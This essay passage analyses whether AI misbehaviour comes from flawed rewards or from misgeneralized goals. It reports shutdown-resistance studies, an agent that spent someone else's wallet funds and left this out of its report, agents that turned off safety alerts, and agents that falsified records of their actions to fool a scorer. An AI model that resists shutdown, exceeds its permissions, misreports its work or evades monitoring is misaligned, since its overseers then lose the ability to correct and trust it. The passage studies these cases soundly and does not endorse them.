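A simple comparison shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of training tasks cannot be solved as intended, and that the grader accepts a share $c$ of attempts to cheat on them. One model cheats when it gets stuck and another stops, but they do equally well on all other tasks. If passing a task earns a reward of 1, the difference between their average rewards is

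$$R_{\text{cheat}} - R_{\text{stop}} = \alpha c.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, the cheat earns 0.025 more per task, and training pushes the model towards cheating. If the grader never accepts a cheat, the difference is zero. Training could still produce a model that cheats, but only if cheating were easier to learn, as running right was for the CoinRun agents.

One part of this case is closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It believes they generalised from this to improvised channels, which they sometimes used in training even when the tool was switched off. If the original rewards for collaboration were correct, this first step fits the definition. But OpenAI also found that training later reinforced the use of improvised channels, so by then the feedback was flawed too. A single behaviour can therefore result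 from both goal misgeneralization and flawed feedback.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published report. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could read what it had done but could not put it in a new situation to see which goal it would follow. OpenAI may prefer to blame flawed rewards because it can fix them, but it gave specific examples that reflect badly on its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

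OpenAI could test whether flawed rewards were the main cause of the cheating by training a similar model with the faulty tasks repaired. If they were, the new model should cheat much less. If it cheated just as much, it would have ended up with the wrong goal despite correct rewards, and the case for goal misgeneralization would be much stronger.

OpenAI has published a different kind of test, which measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses in production, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. Whatever the model was pursuing, it did not pursue it in every context. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the test does not show which of them mattered or what the model had learned.

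### Models that avoided shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the problems. Self-preservation is an obvious goal to propose as an explanation.

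Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation in a similar test. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so even a quick look around the file system counted against it. It complied 7% of the time when they gave it no instructions about shutdown. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When they added that this took priority over all other instructions, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also did so when they said they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under these clearer instructions.

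In the most informative variation, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. A survival drive would give the model as much reason to resist then as before, but a drive to finish the problems would give it none. All three models complied every time. By the formula for random tests, 1,000 runs without resistance make a resistance rate above 0.3% unlikely in that setting. The result counts heavily against a strong survival drive, but the researchers accept that the models may mildly prefer to stay on.

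Ambiguous instructions may not fully explain why models resisted shutdown. When Palisade made the instructions clearer, resistance fell but did not disappear in every model. Palisade was also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions.

Critics objected that the DeepMind explanation does not remove the worry, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is following the logic of Russell's coffee-fetching machine, whether or not it cares about survival for its own sake. The reply was that a goal that comes from a prompt and can be overridden by one clear sentence is much less dangerous than one that persists across conversations. I think both points are right. The tests support the claim that models can treat shutdown as an obstacle to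 a short task, but they provide little evidence of a lasting goal that would make a model resist shutdown when it has no task to finish.

It is also hard to call this goal misgeneralization. When the user asks for finished problems and then announces a shutdown, the intended objective is unclear. It is clearer when the prompt says to allow the shutdown, and some models still resisted. But two explanations fit the same transcripts. Training may have rewarded the models for getting around obstacles, as OpenAI later found with a different model, in which case the reward was at fault. Or training may have rewarded only legitimate work and never included a conflict between finishing a task and shutting down, in which case a tendency to finish no matter what could be a misgeneralized goal.

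### Incidents disclosed in October 2026

Several incidents that companies disclosed in October 2026 also have more than one plausible explanation. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* describes one involving Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police website, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. Carrying out a made-up task on that page more or less meant submitting a false tip, so the instructions explain most of what the model did. It showed poor judgement about the consequences, but we need not suppose that it had a goal of misleading the police.

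In a second case, the model's instructions explain less of its behavior. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an internal OpenAI model that needed test currency, which has no monetary value, for a programming task. When the usual sources failed, it found someone else's wallet and spent the funds. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the money was worthless and effectively abandoned. It left the source of the money out of its final report. OpenAI interprets this as the model substituting its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission.

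The action fits a goal of completing the task, but the reason for the omission is unclear. The model may have concealed the source of the funds because it expected disapproval, or left it out because it considered it unimportant. Replaying the task with an explicit request to list all sources of funds would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that was merely being brief should then mention the wallet. Because the incident happened during training, OpenAI can also check whether the model received a reward for it.

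The third case is the hardest to explain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in an internal system for detecting misbehaviour while they were doing two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. A goal of avoiding monitoring would be much more serious than any in the previous cases. But the agents may have turned off the alerts only because the alerts interfered with the coding. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task with equally inconvenient alerts unrelated to monitoring AI. Agents that avoid oversight should turn these off less often than the alerts that monitor them.

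Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how common any goal is. Outsiders hear about the incidents that companies find and choose to disclose, sometimes long afterward. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of those incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The disclosures also don't include the number of similar tasks that went as intended.

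### Reading too much into behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against attributing too much to AI systems. It compares research on AI "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn human language. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were testing.

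These criticisms apply unevenly to the cases here. When researchers varied the instructions and the timing in the shutdown tests, the results no longer fit the natural description, "the model tried to save itself." The account of the Hugging Face attack includes many anecdotes about agents that greeted one another with excitement or agreed to sacrifice themselves, and readers may come away picturing a society with its own loyalties. The finding that the board mostly attracted agents with unsolved tasks is less vivid, but it is more useful for predicting when the behaviour will occur, and it does not depend on assumptions about what the agents thought or felt.

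The word "scheming" also covers several kinds of concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which were all small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and when they did, they mostly wanted to avoid alerting the companies they were attacking. This is good evidence that the agents concealed misconduct, but weak evidence for deceptive alignment.

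Caution about attributing goals to a system is not a reason to dismiss its behaviour. Hugging Face had to deal with the intruders whatever was going on inside them, whereas the question of whether a chimpanzee understood grammar mattered mainly to scholars. The ape researchers had only a few animals to study, but a developer can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and look at its activations, so it has less excuse for relying on anecdotes. Outsiders usually have only the published excerpts.

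### Written reasoning and awareness of tests

Most of these attributions rest partly on what models wrote before they acted. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating. They wanted to falsify records of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, a company that penalised suspicious reasoning might get models that write more innocently but act the same way.

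The reason a model openly gives for an action may not be what caused it. The model that spent someone else's test currency wrote that the funds were abandoned. That belief may have led it to spend them, or it may have justified a choice the model would have made anyway. Running the task again with a wallet that was clearly in use would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still spent the money, the stated reason made no difference.

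Reading the reasoning is also difficult at this scale. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had used a misleading description to disguise a malicious request. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis, though they noticed no instance of this. The reasoning was also so terse that they were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. This kind of evidence may get worse, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

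Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Awareness can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that treats its situation as a puzzle may sabotage a shutdown it would accept elsewhere. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini did not immediately comply with the shutdown, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% in the smaller set of these runs where Gemini had been explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

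The same excuse is weaker for the Hugging Face agents. They certainly knew they were in a test, since they spent most of their effort fooling its scorer. But some also wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face, and one chose not to delete or restart the company's machines because of the ethical risk. So at least some of them distinguished the test from the real company they were attacking to pass it.
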